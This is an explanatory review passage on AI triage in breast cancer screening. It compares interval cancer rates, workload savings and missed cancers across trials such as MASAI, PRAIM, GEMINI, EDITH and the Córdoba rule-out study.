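The interval cancer rate measures what a round of screening failed to find, whoever read the mammograms. It includes cancers that nobody noticed at screening, which the cancer detection rate leaves out. But it also includes cancers that no reader could have found, because they were invisible on the mammogram or began to grow after it. And it omits some of the harm from triage, because a missed cancer that causes no symptoms is found at the next screening and so is not counted as an interval cancer. A full count needs both interval cancers and cancers found at the next screening, as in the British study by Warren and colleagues.

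Researchers have to wait for the whole screening interval to pass before they can count all the interval cancers. In the Swedish review, 57 per cent of the cancers were found in the second year after screening, and in the Swiss one 63 per cent were. In Bergen, 17 of the 19 invisible cancers were found in the second year. Where women are screened every three years, the wait is longer, which is why Warren and colleagues used mammograms from 2016. A trial also needs time to enrol women. The Swedish MASAI trial enrolled its last participant in December 2022 and published its interval cancer results in January 2026.

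The other difficulty is that interval cancers are rare. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.76 per 1,000 women in MASAI's control group, against 1.55 with AI support, though a radiologist still read every mammogram. Suppose a trial of rule-out triage wants to detect a rise of 20 per cent, from 1.76 to 2.11 per 1,000. The number of women needed in each arm is

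n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates as proportions, 0.00176 and 0.002112. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise. The result is about 245,000 women per arm, or 490,000 in all. That many women would produce about 431 interval cancers in one arm and 517 in the other. The gap of 86 is only 2.8 times its standard error of about 31, which is just enough.

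Even this trial would be far too small to detect the loss that the Norwegian study suggests. If all 107 lost cancers at the 70 per cent cut-off became interval cancers, the rate would rise by 6 per cent. Detecting a rise that small would take about 2.6 million women per arm. At the 90 per cent cut-off the rise would be up to 23 per cent, which 245,000 per arm would probably detect. An interval cancer trial can reveal a badly chosen cut-off, but it can't confirm that a cautious one is harmless. It is much cheaper to have radiologists read the ruled-out examinations for a while and count the cancers they find, because each one is a cancer that triage would have missed, so no control group is needed.

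### One year, two years or three

The harm from a missed cancer depends on how long the woman waits for her next screening. Interval cancer rates roughly indicate how many cancers surface in that time. The American study found 148 within a year of 184,935 mammograms, or 0.8 per 1,000. With screening every two years, the rate was 1.8 per 1,000 in Norway and 2.2 in the Danish study *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*. In Britain, which screens every three years, there were 524 in 134,217 women, or 3.9 per 1,000, according to HealthDay's *Risk Scores Generated by AI Algorithm Can ID Interval Breast Cancers* (2025).

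The median size of the lost cancers was 10 millimetres. If a tumour of that size doubled in volume every six months, its diameter would reach about 16 millimetres after one year, 25 after two and 40 after three. If its volume took a year to double, its diameter would reach about 13, 16 and 20 millimetres. Tumours larger than 20 millimetres count as a more advanced stage, so the faster-growing tumour would pass that limit before a two-year screening but not before a yearly one. Many women would notice a lump before then and see a doctor, unless the recent normal result had reassured them.

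The same cut-off is therefore riskier in a programme with a longer screening interval. British women may wait three times as long between mammograms as women screened every year, so a British programme would have reason to rule out fewer examinations.

The wait could also last more than one interval. A small cancer will usually score higher once it has grown, but one that looks like harmless asymmetry could score low again two years later. A programme could prevent this by having radiologists read the next mammogram of every woman whose last one went unread. With a cut-off that rules out 70 per cent of mammograms, this would lower the caseload reduction to between 35 per cent (if the same women score low every time) and 41 per cent (if scores vary at random from one round to the next).

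## Prospective studies in which a radiologist still reads low-scoring mammograms

Simulations reuse radiologists' past decisions, so they cannot show how people behave once software scores their worklist. Six large studies have examined this in working screening services or are about to. In all six, at least one person reads every mammogram, however low its score.

| Study | Design | Women | Who reads a low-scoring examination |
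|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | Randomised trial | 105,915 | One radiologist, who sees the score |
| PRAIM, Germany | Observational study | 463,094 | Two radiologists, who may see a "normal" tag |
| Capital Region of Denmark | Comparison before and after AI | About 119,000 | One radiologist |
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | Paired comparison on the same women | 55,581 | Two radiologists, who do not see the score |
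| GEMINI, Scotland | Live extra check, with simulated triage | 10,889 | Two readers (one in the simulations) |
| EDITH, United Kingdom | Randomised trial, recruiting since November 2026 | 660,000 planned | One reader in the AI groups, two in the control group |

### MASAI: one reader for nine-tenths of women

Of the six studies, only the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) has both randomised women and reported results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, its researchers assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported reading and 52,872 to ordinary double reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Sweden invites most women for screening every 18 to 24 months.

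In the AI group, Transpara 1.7 scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score of every examination and, for scores of 8 to 10, the software's marks on the images.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 per cent of examinations went to a single reader. This explains nearly all of the reduction in workload, which is counted in readings rather than hours. If 90 women in 100 get one reading and 10 get two, radiologists do 110 readings instead of 200, or 45 per cent fewer. The trial measured a 44 per cent reduction.

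The first analysis covered 80,033 women. Radiologists detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.1 when they did not, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. They recalled 2.2 per cent of women with AI and 2.0 per cent without. In the full trial, they detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29 per cent. Ciurescu and colleagues give a confidence interval of 9 to 51 per cent for this increase.

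The interval cancers took two more years to count. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) sets out the results:

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen-detected cancers | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
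| Large interval cancers | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of an aggressive subtype | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 81% | 74% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The interval cancer rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, which met the trial's test of non-inferiority but does not establish that AI lowers the rate. The trial had only 175 interval cancers, so the counts are compatible with anything from a fall of about 35 per cent to a rise of about 18 per cent. The expert position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also describes the reduction as non-significant.

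Radiologists detected 76 more cancers at screening with AI than without it, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, so about 65 more cancers probably remained undetected after two years among the women screened without AI. Ordinary reading would probably have found some of these at the next screening, while others may never have caused symptoms. The next screening round should help to show how many belong to each type.

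MASAI took place in one country, with one type of mammography machine and one AI product, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Their experience matters most for the low-scoring examinations, because a single radiologist read each one and had to catch anything the software missed.

### PRAIM: radiologists chose when to use the AI

The German study PRAIM is more than four times as large as MASAI, but it was not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 463,094 women whom 119 radiologists screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The analysis includes 461,818 of them, excluding those with cancelled examinations or missing outcomes. The paper's affiliations include Vara, which makes the software and holds a European certificate for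 it.

In PRAIM, the software tagged the least suspicious 56.7 per cent of examinations as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5 per cent, it worked as a safety net. The radiologist first read the images without help, and only if the verdict was normal did the software show an alert and outline the suspicious region. The radiologist could then change the verdict or keep it. Two radiologists read every examination, tagged or not, as the German programme requires.

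An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists reported it in the AI software's viewer, and to the control group if neither did. For most women in the AI group (152,970 of 260,739), only one radiologist used the viewer. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use it, so the same radiologist usually contributed to both groups.

The "normal" tag was visible in the worklist before anyone opened the images, and during the study the researchers learned that some radiologists were using it to choose their software. These radiologists read all the normal-tagged examinations in the AI viewer, one after another, and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They did this because the AI viewer could not enlarge all four images at once for part of the study, and because consensus meetings ran more smoothly when both readers had made their notes in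 the same program.

This habit moved suspicious examinations, and therefore cancers, into the control group. The software had tagged 59.4 per cent of examinations in the AI group as normal, against 53.3 per cent in the control group. An unadjusted comparison would credit ordinary reading with the extra cancers and make the AI look worse than it was.

Eisemann and colleagues dropped their original analysis and tested several corrections on simulated data. They kept the only one that was both unbiased and sensitive enough, which weights each examination by how likely it was to end up in each group, given its tag and its pair of readers. Examinations about equally likely to end up in either group count most, while those from radiologists who almost always or almost never used the AI count little.

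| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers detected, weighted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, weighted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The weighted gain in detection is 17.6 per cent, with a confidence interval of 5.7 to 30.8 per cent. The recall result depends even more on the correction, which changes it from six extra recalls per 1,000 women to one fewer. When the team ran the same method on a comparison with no real intervention, it gave a difference of 0.8 per cent. This small difference is reassuring, but its interval ran from −9.9 to 11.6 per cent, so the check could not rule out a remaining bias of several per cent.

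Such a bias could arise because the weights distinguish only "normal" from "not normal". If radiologists also sent the most suspicious of the untagged examinations to their usual viewer, the control group would still have too many cancers, and the true gain would be larger than 17.6 per cent. Ciurescu and colleagues suspect the opposite error. They warn that the larger and more precise gains come from non-randomised studies, as one would expect if confounding produced them. But here the randomised trial found the larger gain, 29 per cent, so PRAIM's result doesn't look inflated.

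A greater worry is that, of the one additional cancer per 1,000 women, 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, which may never spread, and only 0.4 was invasive. Eisemann and colleagues followed the women for at least 200 days, long enough to confirm a diagnosis after recall but not to count interval cancers.

### Denmark and Stockholm

The Capital Region of Denmark uses AI in its routine screening service. One radiologist reads the low-scoring examinations, and two read the others with help from the software. Readings fell by 33.5 per cent, which means about two-thirds of examinations went to a single reader.

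*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after the region introduced the software, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women and false positives fell from 2.39 to 1.63 per cent. The share of cancers no larger than one centimetre rose from 36.6 to 44.9 per cent. Recalls fell by 20.5 per cent, whereas they rose slightly in MASAI.

These are good results from ordinary working conditions, but a before-and-after comparison also reflects other changes between the two periods, such as in the staff, the women's ages or the time since their last mammogram. The pandemic disrupted screening in many countries during those years, which could have changed detection rates regardless of AI.

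ScreenTrustCAD avoided that problem by giving every woman both kinds of reading. Karin Dembrower, who had led the 2020 Swedish simulation, and her colleagues had two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and used the software as a third reader. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, an examination went to the consensus meeting if its AI score passed a preset level, even when neither radiologist had marked it.

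With three independent opinions on the same women, the researchers could work out what any combination of readers would have found. Dembrower and colleagues reported that one radiologist plus AI detected 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists (confidence interval 0 to 9 per cent) and recalled 4 per cent fewer women. All three readers together found more cancers than the two radiologists. The radiologists could not see the AI scores, so a low score could not have made them less careful. But each knew that a colleague would read the same images, and someone reading alone might work differently.

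### GEMINI: seventeen workflows, none without a reader

The GEMINI study took place in Aberdeen, where 17,421 women attended screening between February and October 2023. Two people read every mammogram without seeing the AI's output, and a third settled disagreements. If the software recommended a recall and the readers had not, two or three senior readers looked again with the suspicious regions outlined on the images. De Vries and colleagues counted 1,345 such reviews, 63 per cent of which took no more than 30 seconds. The reviews led to 55 recalls, which detected 11 cancers in addition to the 106 that ordinary reading had found.

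This extra check was the only live use of the software. The researchers used its recorded results to simulate triage, and compared 17 prespecified workflows with different settings and combinations. In the triage workflows, the first human reader still reads every mammogram, and the software replaces the second reader when its result matches the first reader's. A stricter form, "triage negatives", allows this only when both results are that the woman needs no recall.

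| Workflow | Change in human readings | Change in recall rate | Cancers compared with double reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra check only (live) | +6% | +11.3% | 11 more |
| Triage, most specific setting | −44% | −5.8% | 1 fewer |
| Triage negatives | −37% | −12.2% | Same |
| Triage negatives plus extra check (main workflow) | −31% | −0.8% | 11 more |

The saving in the last row assumes that one person does each extra review. With three people it falls to 19 per cent.

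The evaluation included 10,889 women, fewer than two-thirds of those who attended. The images of 4,992 women never reached the software because an old coding fault made the mammographers' computer sessions time out after 30 minutes of inactivity. These women had almost the same cancer detection and recall rates as everyone else, so the loss probably did not distort the results. Another 1,260 examinations, 10.4 per cent of those received, fell outside the software's intended use.

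de Vries and colleagues acknowledge that the improvements would look smaller across everyone who attends. If the main workflow had covered only the 10,889 women while two people read the mammograms of the others, the saving would have been about 20 per cent instead of 31. A programme that fixed the fault but not the exclusions would save about 28 per cent.

The IT error harmed no one because people still read every mammogram. Under rule-out triage, attaching a low score to the wrong woman's images would be a more dangerous fault.

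### EDITH: a trial of 660,000 women

Recruitment for EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) began at Cambridge University Hospitals in November 2026. The trial will run at about 30 screening sites, with £10 million from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research, as Zhang (2026) reports in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, a Chinese news agency story. The design is on the trial registry, in ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025). The researchers randomise clinic days instead of individual women, in equal numbers, to three kinds of reading:

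- In the control group, two people read each mammogram.
- In one AI group, a person reads first and the software takes the place of the second reader.
- In the other AI group, the software scores the mammogram first. One person reads it if the likelihood of cancer is low and two if it is high, and they know the software's result. A very high score always goes to arbitration.

Each site uses one AI product, which the researchers assign at random. Women whose mammograms the software cannot read, for example because of implants, get two human readers but still count in their clinic day's group. The result will therefore include women like those GEMINI had to leave out. Women can opt out of the trial.

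To succeed on detection, an AI group must find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women than the control group, a target taken from MASAI. It can recall at most two more women per 1,000 than the control group. The first analysis will come before the interval cancers have been counted. Enrolment is due to end in November 2028 and British women are screened every three years, so a full count of them is unlikely before the end of 2031.

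EDITH should give a much more precise count of interval cancers than MASAI did. Each group will have about 220,000 women, and British programmes record about 3.9 interval cancers per 1,000 over three years. By the standard sample-size formula, groups of that size can detect a rise of about 14 per cent, though the smallest detectable rise will be slightly larger because the trial randomises whole clinic days. If the trial goes well, the health service may let one person instead of two read some mammograms, but EDITH does not test leaving mammograms unread.

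### What carries over to an unread mammogram

These studies support two claims that rule-out triage depends on. The first is that AI scores sort women by risk very effectively in live screening. In PRAIM, radiologists found 0.17 cancers per 1,000 examinations tagged "normal" and 14.2 per 1,000 among the rest, more than 80 times the rate. The second is that one reader with AI can do as well as two without it, at least for cancers detected at screening. MASAI showed this in a randomised trial, and ScreenTrustCAD found the same by a different method.

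Neither claim covers mammograms that no radiologist reads. Suppose a woman in MASAI had an examination that scored 4, and the one radiologist who read it noticed a change since her previous mammogram and recalled her. If she turned out to have cancer, the trial counted it among the 338 screen-detected cancers in the AI group and credited it to AI-supported reading. Under rule-out triage, nobody would have read the examination and screening would have missed the cancer. The more cancers the single reader finds in low-scoring examinations, the better the trial's results look and the worse rule-out triage would have done in its place.

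ecancer quotes Jessie Gommers, first author of the final MASAI paper, as saying that the study does not support replacing professionals with AI, since the method still needs at least one radiologist to read each mammogram.

In the 2022 Norwegian simulation, which used the same version of Transpara as MASAI, 2.3 per cent of screen-detected cancers had scores up to 5, 4.4 per cent up to 7, and 13.2 per cent up to 9. If the same shares held for MASAI's 338 cancers, the single reader caught roughly 8 cancers with scores up to 5, 15 with scores up to 7, and 45 with scores up to 9.

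Leaving every examination up to 7 unread would then have reduced the AI group's screen-detected cancers from 338 to about 323, still well above the control group's 262. But if all 15 missed cancers had been diagnosed before the next screening, the AI group would have had 97 interval cancers instead of 82, slightly more than the control group's 93. With a cut-off of 5, it would have had about 90. Both interval-cancer figures are upper limits, since many of the missed cancers would have gone unnoticed until the next mammogram, and one reader would probably have caught fewer of them than Norway's two. Still, MASAI's advantage on interval cancers is small enough that a moderately high cut-off could eliminate it.

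### The cancers that readers caught

Eisemann and colleagues published the number of cancers that radiologists in PRAIM found among examinations the software had tagged as normal, so a count can replace the estimate.

| Examinations tagged "normal" | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled | 1,905 | 1,162 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Examinations per cancer found | 7,700 | 4,300 |
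| Share of all cancers found in the group | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| False recalls per cancer found | 94 | 45 |

The 45 cancers are 1.6 per cent of the 2,881 found in the study. In the million Norwegian examinations, a later version of the same software would have missed 0.4 per cent of screen-detected cancers with half of the examinations left unread, and 1.8 per cent with 70 per cent unread. PRAIM's 1.6 per cent, with 57 per cent of examinations tagged, is towards the upper end of that range. The company updated the AI models three times during the German study, so older versions scored many of the women's mammograms.

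Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among the normal-tagged examinations, but would have found about 36 at the control group's rate. One explanation is that the tag made them less careful. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may exploit automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion, though they use this to explain fewer false recalls.

The other explanation is the radiologists' choice of viewer. A radiologist who noticed something odd on an examination tagged normal may have switched to the usual software for a better look, so that the cancer was counted in the control group. The two groups also had different mixes of sites and readers. With so few cancers, the difference is only just larger than chance would produce, and the published counts are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

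For rule-out triage, the control group's figure is probably the better guide, because the cancers lost by leaving a mammogram unread are those that ordinary reading would have found. That figure is one cancer for every 8,000 women screened, compared with one in 10,300 for the study as a whole and one in 9,500 at the 70 per cent cut-off in Norway. If some of the control group's cancers came from radiologists switching viewers, the true rate would be lower.

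Leaving normal-tagged examinations unread would save many readings. In the control group, radiologists did about 8,600 readings of these examinations for each cancer they found there. They also recalled 45 healthy women for each of those cancers. That is well below the European value of 111 false recalls per cancer that Fan and colleagues estimated, and the AI group's 94 is also below it. As in the Norwegian simulations, the case for rule-out therefore rests on saving radiologists' time.

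Eisemann and colleagues also modelled rule-out triage. If the software had tagged an examination in the AI group as normal, they counted it as normal, whatever the radiologists had decided, and they compared the result with the unchanged control group. In this model, readings fell by 56.7 per cent and recalls by 15 per cent. Cancer detection was 16.7 per cent higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6 per cent higher when radiologists read every examination.

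This comparison supports rule-out triage less strongly than it appears to, because it combines two changes that have opposite effects. The safety net led radiologists to 204 cancers that they had first passed as normal, while leaving the tagged examinations unread would have lost 20. A programme that adopted the safety net and kept its readers would have both the 204 and the 20. The modelled scenario therefore shows that a programme adopting both changes could do better than ordinary double reading, but the gain from the alerts hides the loss from the unread mammograms.

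The number of missed cancers may also be larger than 20. The radiologists in the study could see the tag, and if it led them to overlook cancers, that figure is too low. Like the earlier simulations, the scenario assumes that radiologists would read the remaining 43 per cent as before.

A remaining reader also protects against shifts in the software's scores like those in the Swiss and British programmes. In all of these studies, a person would still have seen a large tumour even if the software had wrongly given the mammogram a low score. MASAI used one type of machine throughout, and GEMINI froze changes to its machines for seven months, so such shifts had little opportunity to occur in either study.

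EDITH could improve on PRAIM's count because one person will read each low-likelihood mammogram in its triage group, which is large enough to produce a useful number of cancers. If the software rates 57 per cent of the group's 220,000 women as low-likelihood and cancers turn up at PRAIM's overall rate, these readers will find about 20. Randomisation would also remove the problem of radiologists choosing their own cases. However, the readers will know the software's result, so the count may again be too low. Only a study that leaves low-scoring mammograms unread, as the Córdoba trial did, can show how radiologists and women fare when that happens.

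## The Córdoba trial of leaving low-scoring mammograms unread

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested rule-out triage more directly than MASAI or PRAIM did. AI software classed 19,917 screening mammograms as normal on its own, but two radiologists also read each of them in the usual way, so no woman depended on the software alone.

### The simulation of 2021

The trial grew out of a simulation at the same hospital, the Reina Sofía. José Luis Raya-Povedano and colleagues reported the simulation in *AI-based Strategies to Reduce Workload in Breast Cancer Screening* (2021). They used 15,987 examinations from an earlier study, in which women had both digital mammography and tomosynthesis in 2015 or 2016. These women had 113 known cancers, of which 98 were detected at screening and 15 were interval cancers.

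The team simulated triage with Transpara 1.6 in the usual way, but also counted a woman as recalled if the radiologists had cleared her examination and the software had rated it very suspicious.

| | Double reading, digital mammography | Double reading, tomosynthesis | Simulated triage, tomosynthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' reading time | 222 hours | 568 hours | 156 hours |
| Cancers detected (of 113) | 76 | 92 | 95 |
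| Women recalled | 807 | 706 | 588 |

With triage, more than 70 per cent of examinations would have gone unread. Dividing the hours by the number of readings gives about 25 seconds per reading for digital mammography and 64 for tomosynthesis. A programme could therefore have switched to tomosynthesis with triage, detected a quarter more cancers and still spent 30 per cent less time reading than before. In HospiMedica's *Mammography AI Could Sharply Reduce Radiology Workload*, Raya-Povedano suggests that AI might make this switch possible.

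The three additional cancers are a net figure, because automatic recalls added some cancers and leaving examinations unread may have missed others. The simulation therefore does not show that the unread examinations were free of detectable cancer. AuntMinnie describes one of the added cancers, in a 66-year-old woman whom no radiologist had recalled. The software marked a spiky mass that turned out, four months later, to be a 6-millimetre invasive cancer.

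The team needed a trial to find out how radiologists would perform if they read only the most suspicious 30 per cent of examinations. They submitted one to the registry six weeks after the simulation appeared.

### Two readings of the same women

Syfrah (2021) reproduces the trial's registry entry, which cites the simulation as background. The trial's hypothesis was that reading only examinations with a score above 7 would cut the workload by more than half without worsening detection or recall. Women aged 50 to 71 who came for routine screening between March 2022 and January 2024 could take part if they consented and had no breast implants or symptoms. The trial included 31,301 women, of whom 17,333 had digital mammography and 13,968 had tomosynthesis, all on Hologic machines.

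Each examination went through two strategies in parallel:

- In the standard strategy, two radiologists read it independently without AI.
- In the AI strategy, Transpara 1.7 gave it a score from 1 to 10. A score of 1 to 7 meant a normal result with no radiologist. Two radiologists read examinations that scored 8 to 10, with the software's help.

The trial's AI strategy did not recall anyone automatically, whereas the simulated one did. The programme has no consensus meeting, so one radiologist's suspicion is enough for a recall.

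If a woman with cancer had an examination that scored 5, but one of the standard readers noticed a faint mass and recalled her, she was still diagnosed. The trial counted her cancer as detected by the standard strategy and missed by the AI strategy. As in ScreenTrustCAD, each woman serves as her own comparison, so this kind of trial needs far fewer women than one that randomises them.

### Workload, detection and recall

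The figures below come from OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the fullest report of the results.

| | Standard strategy | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Screen-detected cancers | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% |
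| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 13.19% | 13.23% |

The AI strategy cut readings by 63.6 per cent, less than the 70 per cent that a cut-off of 7 should remove on Transpara's scale.

Cancer detection rose by 15.2 per cent, which met the trial's tests for non-inferiority and superiority. The table implies about 1,501 recalls under the standard strategy and 1,723 under the AI strategy. Of the 222 additional recalls, 30 found cancer and 192 were false alarms, or about six false recalls for each additional cancer. Fan and colleagues' European estimate puts the acceptable number at 111, so the trade-off was very good by that standard.

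The AI strategy detected 10.1 per cent more invasive cancers (about 16) and 35 per cent more carcinomas in situ (about 14). The invasive cancers included a higher proportion of small, low-grade tumours and tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Some of the women with these cancers benefited from an early diagnosis, but others may have had a cancer that would never have harmed them.

### Recall missed its margin

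Reports of the trial differ on recall. AuntMinnie and the radiologist Manisha Bahl, in a video commentary, *Breast Imaging in Focus* (2026), both report that the trial achieved non-inferiority on recall. Bahl also describes the rise in recall as not statistically significant.

Both are wrong. The trial's abstract, which France's national cancer institute reprints under the title *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), states that recall was "not noninferior". Recall was 14.8 per cent higher (confidence interval 9.0 to 20.6 per cent). OncoDaily gives the margin as a relative difference of 5 per cent, which would have allowed the rate to rise from 4.8 to about 5.0 per cent. The whole interval is above that margin, and because it excludes zero, the rise was statistically significant.

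The simulation had predicted the opposite, a fall in recall of about 17 per cent, but in the trial radiologists made new decisions while viewing the software's marks.

### Eleven cancers below the cut-off

The two strategies together found 252 cancers. Both found 174 of them, the AI strategy alone found 54 and the standard strategy alone found 24. Of those 24 cancers, 11 were in examinations that the software had ruled out. The other 13 were in retained examinations that the radiologists with AI support had passed as normal.

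All 54 additional cancers came from retained examinations, since an unread examination cannot lead to a recall. Among the retained examinations, radiologists found 187 cancers without AI and 228 with it, a gain of 41. Leaving the low-scoring examinations unread lost 11 cancers, which reduced the overall gain to the reported 30.

If the radiologists had read the retained examinations no better than the standard readers did, the AI strategy would have found 187 cancers instead of 198. That 5.6 per cent loss is slightly worse than the 5 per cent margin, so the trial's success on detection depended on the improved reading of the retained examinations.

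The loss agrees reasonably well with the 2022 Norwegian simulation, where the same version of Transpara would have missed 4.4 per cent of screen-detected cancers at the same cut-off. Because the Córdoba figure is based on only 11 cancers, the true loss there could be between about 3 and 10 per cent. The observed loss was one woman in 2,800 screened, compared with one in 8,000 in PRAIM's control group, where a different product had tagged fewer examinations as normal.

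ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) reports that ten of the 11 cancers (91 per cent) had been spotted by only one of the two standard readers, which suggests that they were hard to see. A programme with consensus meetings might have dismissed some of them, so its measured loss could be smaller than Córdoba's.

The same page compares 11 cancers missed with Transpara against 54 missed without it. The 11 excludes 13 cancers that radiologists missed while using the software, so the like-for-like figures are 24 and 54. The AI strategy still missed far fewer cancers, but the comparison provides little evidence about leaving mammograms unread, because radiologists reading with AI found all 54.

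### What AI support does when everyone is still read

A third strategy, in which two radiologists read every examination with AI support, would have separated the two effects. The trial did not include it, but Córdoba had worked that way throughout the previous year. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023) compared 11,998 women from that year with the same number of similar women from the year before that, when radiologists had no AI.

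Detection rose from 5.8 to 9.0 cancers per 1,000 women, and recall from 5.4 to 6.1 per cent. Recall rose by the same 0.7 percentage points in the trial, which suggests that the increase came more from the software's support than from triage. The rise in detection is less reliable. The comparison year began in March 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting screening, and women who had missed an appointment may have come in the following year with more cancers.

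In the earlier study, the software put 7,917 examinations in its lowest risk band, and radiologists found one cancer among them. At the trial's rate of 11 in 19,917, they would have found about four. Chance could explain the difference. The radiologists may also have been less careful where the software had marked nothing, because they saw its findings as they read. The "normal" tag may have had the same effect in PRAIM. The trial's standard readers did not see AI results, so their count is the better guide to how many cancers triage would miss.

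### Flat images and tomosynthesis

According to the abstract, detection rose by 1.6 cancers per 1,000 women and recall by 1.3 percentage points in digital mammography, while both remained stable in tomosynthesis. The table below gives estimates of the number of unread examinations, based on the reported workload reductions, and of the reading time saved, based on the simulation's 25 and 64 seconds per reading.

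| | Digital mammography | Tomosynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 17,333 | 13,968 |
| Reduction in readings | 62.1% | 65.5% |
| Examinations unread | About 10,760 | About 9,150 |
| Additional cancers detected | About 28 | About 2 |
| Additional recalls | About 225 | About 0 |
| Detected cancers lost below the cut-off | 2 | 9 |
| Reading time saved | About 150 hours | About 325 hours |

For digital mammography, the extra recalls could take more time than triage saved. If each took an hour of a radiologist's time, as Hovda and colleagues assumed in Norway, the 225 extra recalls would take 225 hours, while triage saved only 150 hours of reading. The strategy would break even at about 40 minutes per recall. For programmes that use digital mammography, the trial therefore supports AI-assisted reading as a way to find more cancers but offers weak evidence that it reduces radiologists' workload.

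In tomosynthesis, triage saved about 325 hours without increasing recalls, but nine of the 11 cancers it missed were in this group. That is roughly one missed cancer per 1,000 unread examinations, compared with one per 5,400 for digital mammography. A split this uneven would rarely occur by chance, though the numbers are small. AI-supported reading of the retained examinations found enough additional cancers to offset those missed, but few beyond that.

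The earlier Córdoba study found the opposite, a larger gain from AI support in tomosynthesis than in digital mammography. Neither result is strong enough to show which type of imaging gains more. AuntMinnie reports that the researchers called for more research on how the software performs on tomosynthesis.

### What the trial could not measure

The trial cannot measure the AI strategy's interval cancer rate because each woman's mammogram was read under both strategies. If only the standard readers found a cancer, the woman went on to treatment, so nobody can know whether it would otherwise have appeared as a lump before her next mammogram or been found then. Any interval cancers that appear among the 31,301 women will have been missed by both strategies, so they cannot show which strategy misses more. The registry entry does not list interval cancers as an outcome. MASAI could compare interval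 cancers because each woman in that trial had only one kind of reading.

As in simulations without follow-up, the count of 11 leaves out any cancers that the standard readers overlooked in the ruled-out examinations.

The trial also did not test how people behave when mammograms are actually left unread. Radiologists knew which strategy they were reading for, and those in the AI strategy knew that two colleagues would also read every examination. Without that backup, they might recall more women or feel more pressure on each decision. The women never had to decide whether to accept a normal result from software alone.

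Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* quotes Elías-Cabot and her colleagues as calling for automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the software before any programme adopts the method. A radiologist who sees a blurred image can ask for another, but if no radiologist reads the mammogram, the radiographer or an automated check has to detect the problem.

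The results come from one hospital's programme, one make of mammography machine and one AI product, which the radiologists had already used for a year. Radiologists new to the software might find fewer extra cancers with its help.

ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, was also involved in the research. Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)* lists the Maimónides Biomedical Research Institute of Córdoba as the trial's sponsor. But one of the paper's five authors, Alejandro Rodríguez-Ruiz, was one of two ScreenPoint employees on Raya-Povedano and Romero-Martín's simulation paper. ScreenPoint promotes the results on its website, where it also says that neither its American clearance nor its European certificate covers rule-out use.

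## Reading the mammograms that remain

In Córdoba, leaving low-scoring mammograms unread cut the radiologists' readings by 63.6 per cent. It probably cut their work by less, because the remaining examinations take longer to read and lead to most of the recalls. Radiologists may also read differently once most of the normal examinations are removed.

### Examinations, readings and hours

Studies use the word "workload" for three different counts:

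- **Examinations read** are those that at least one radiologist looks at.
- **Readings** count each time a radiologist interprets an examination, which makes two per examination in double reading.
- **Hours** are the time radiologists spend, sometimes including consensus meetings and the assessment of recalled women.

MASAI cut readings by 44 per cent but did not reduce the number of examinations read, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. Rule-out triage cuts readings and examinations read by the same percentage if two radiologists read every remaining mammogram. The percentage is also a poor measure of the software, because it depends on the cut-off the operator chooses. For this reason, Ciurescu and colleagues chose not to average the reductions in their review.

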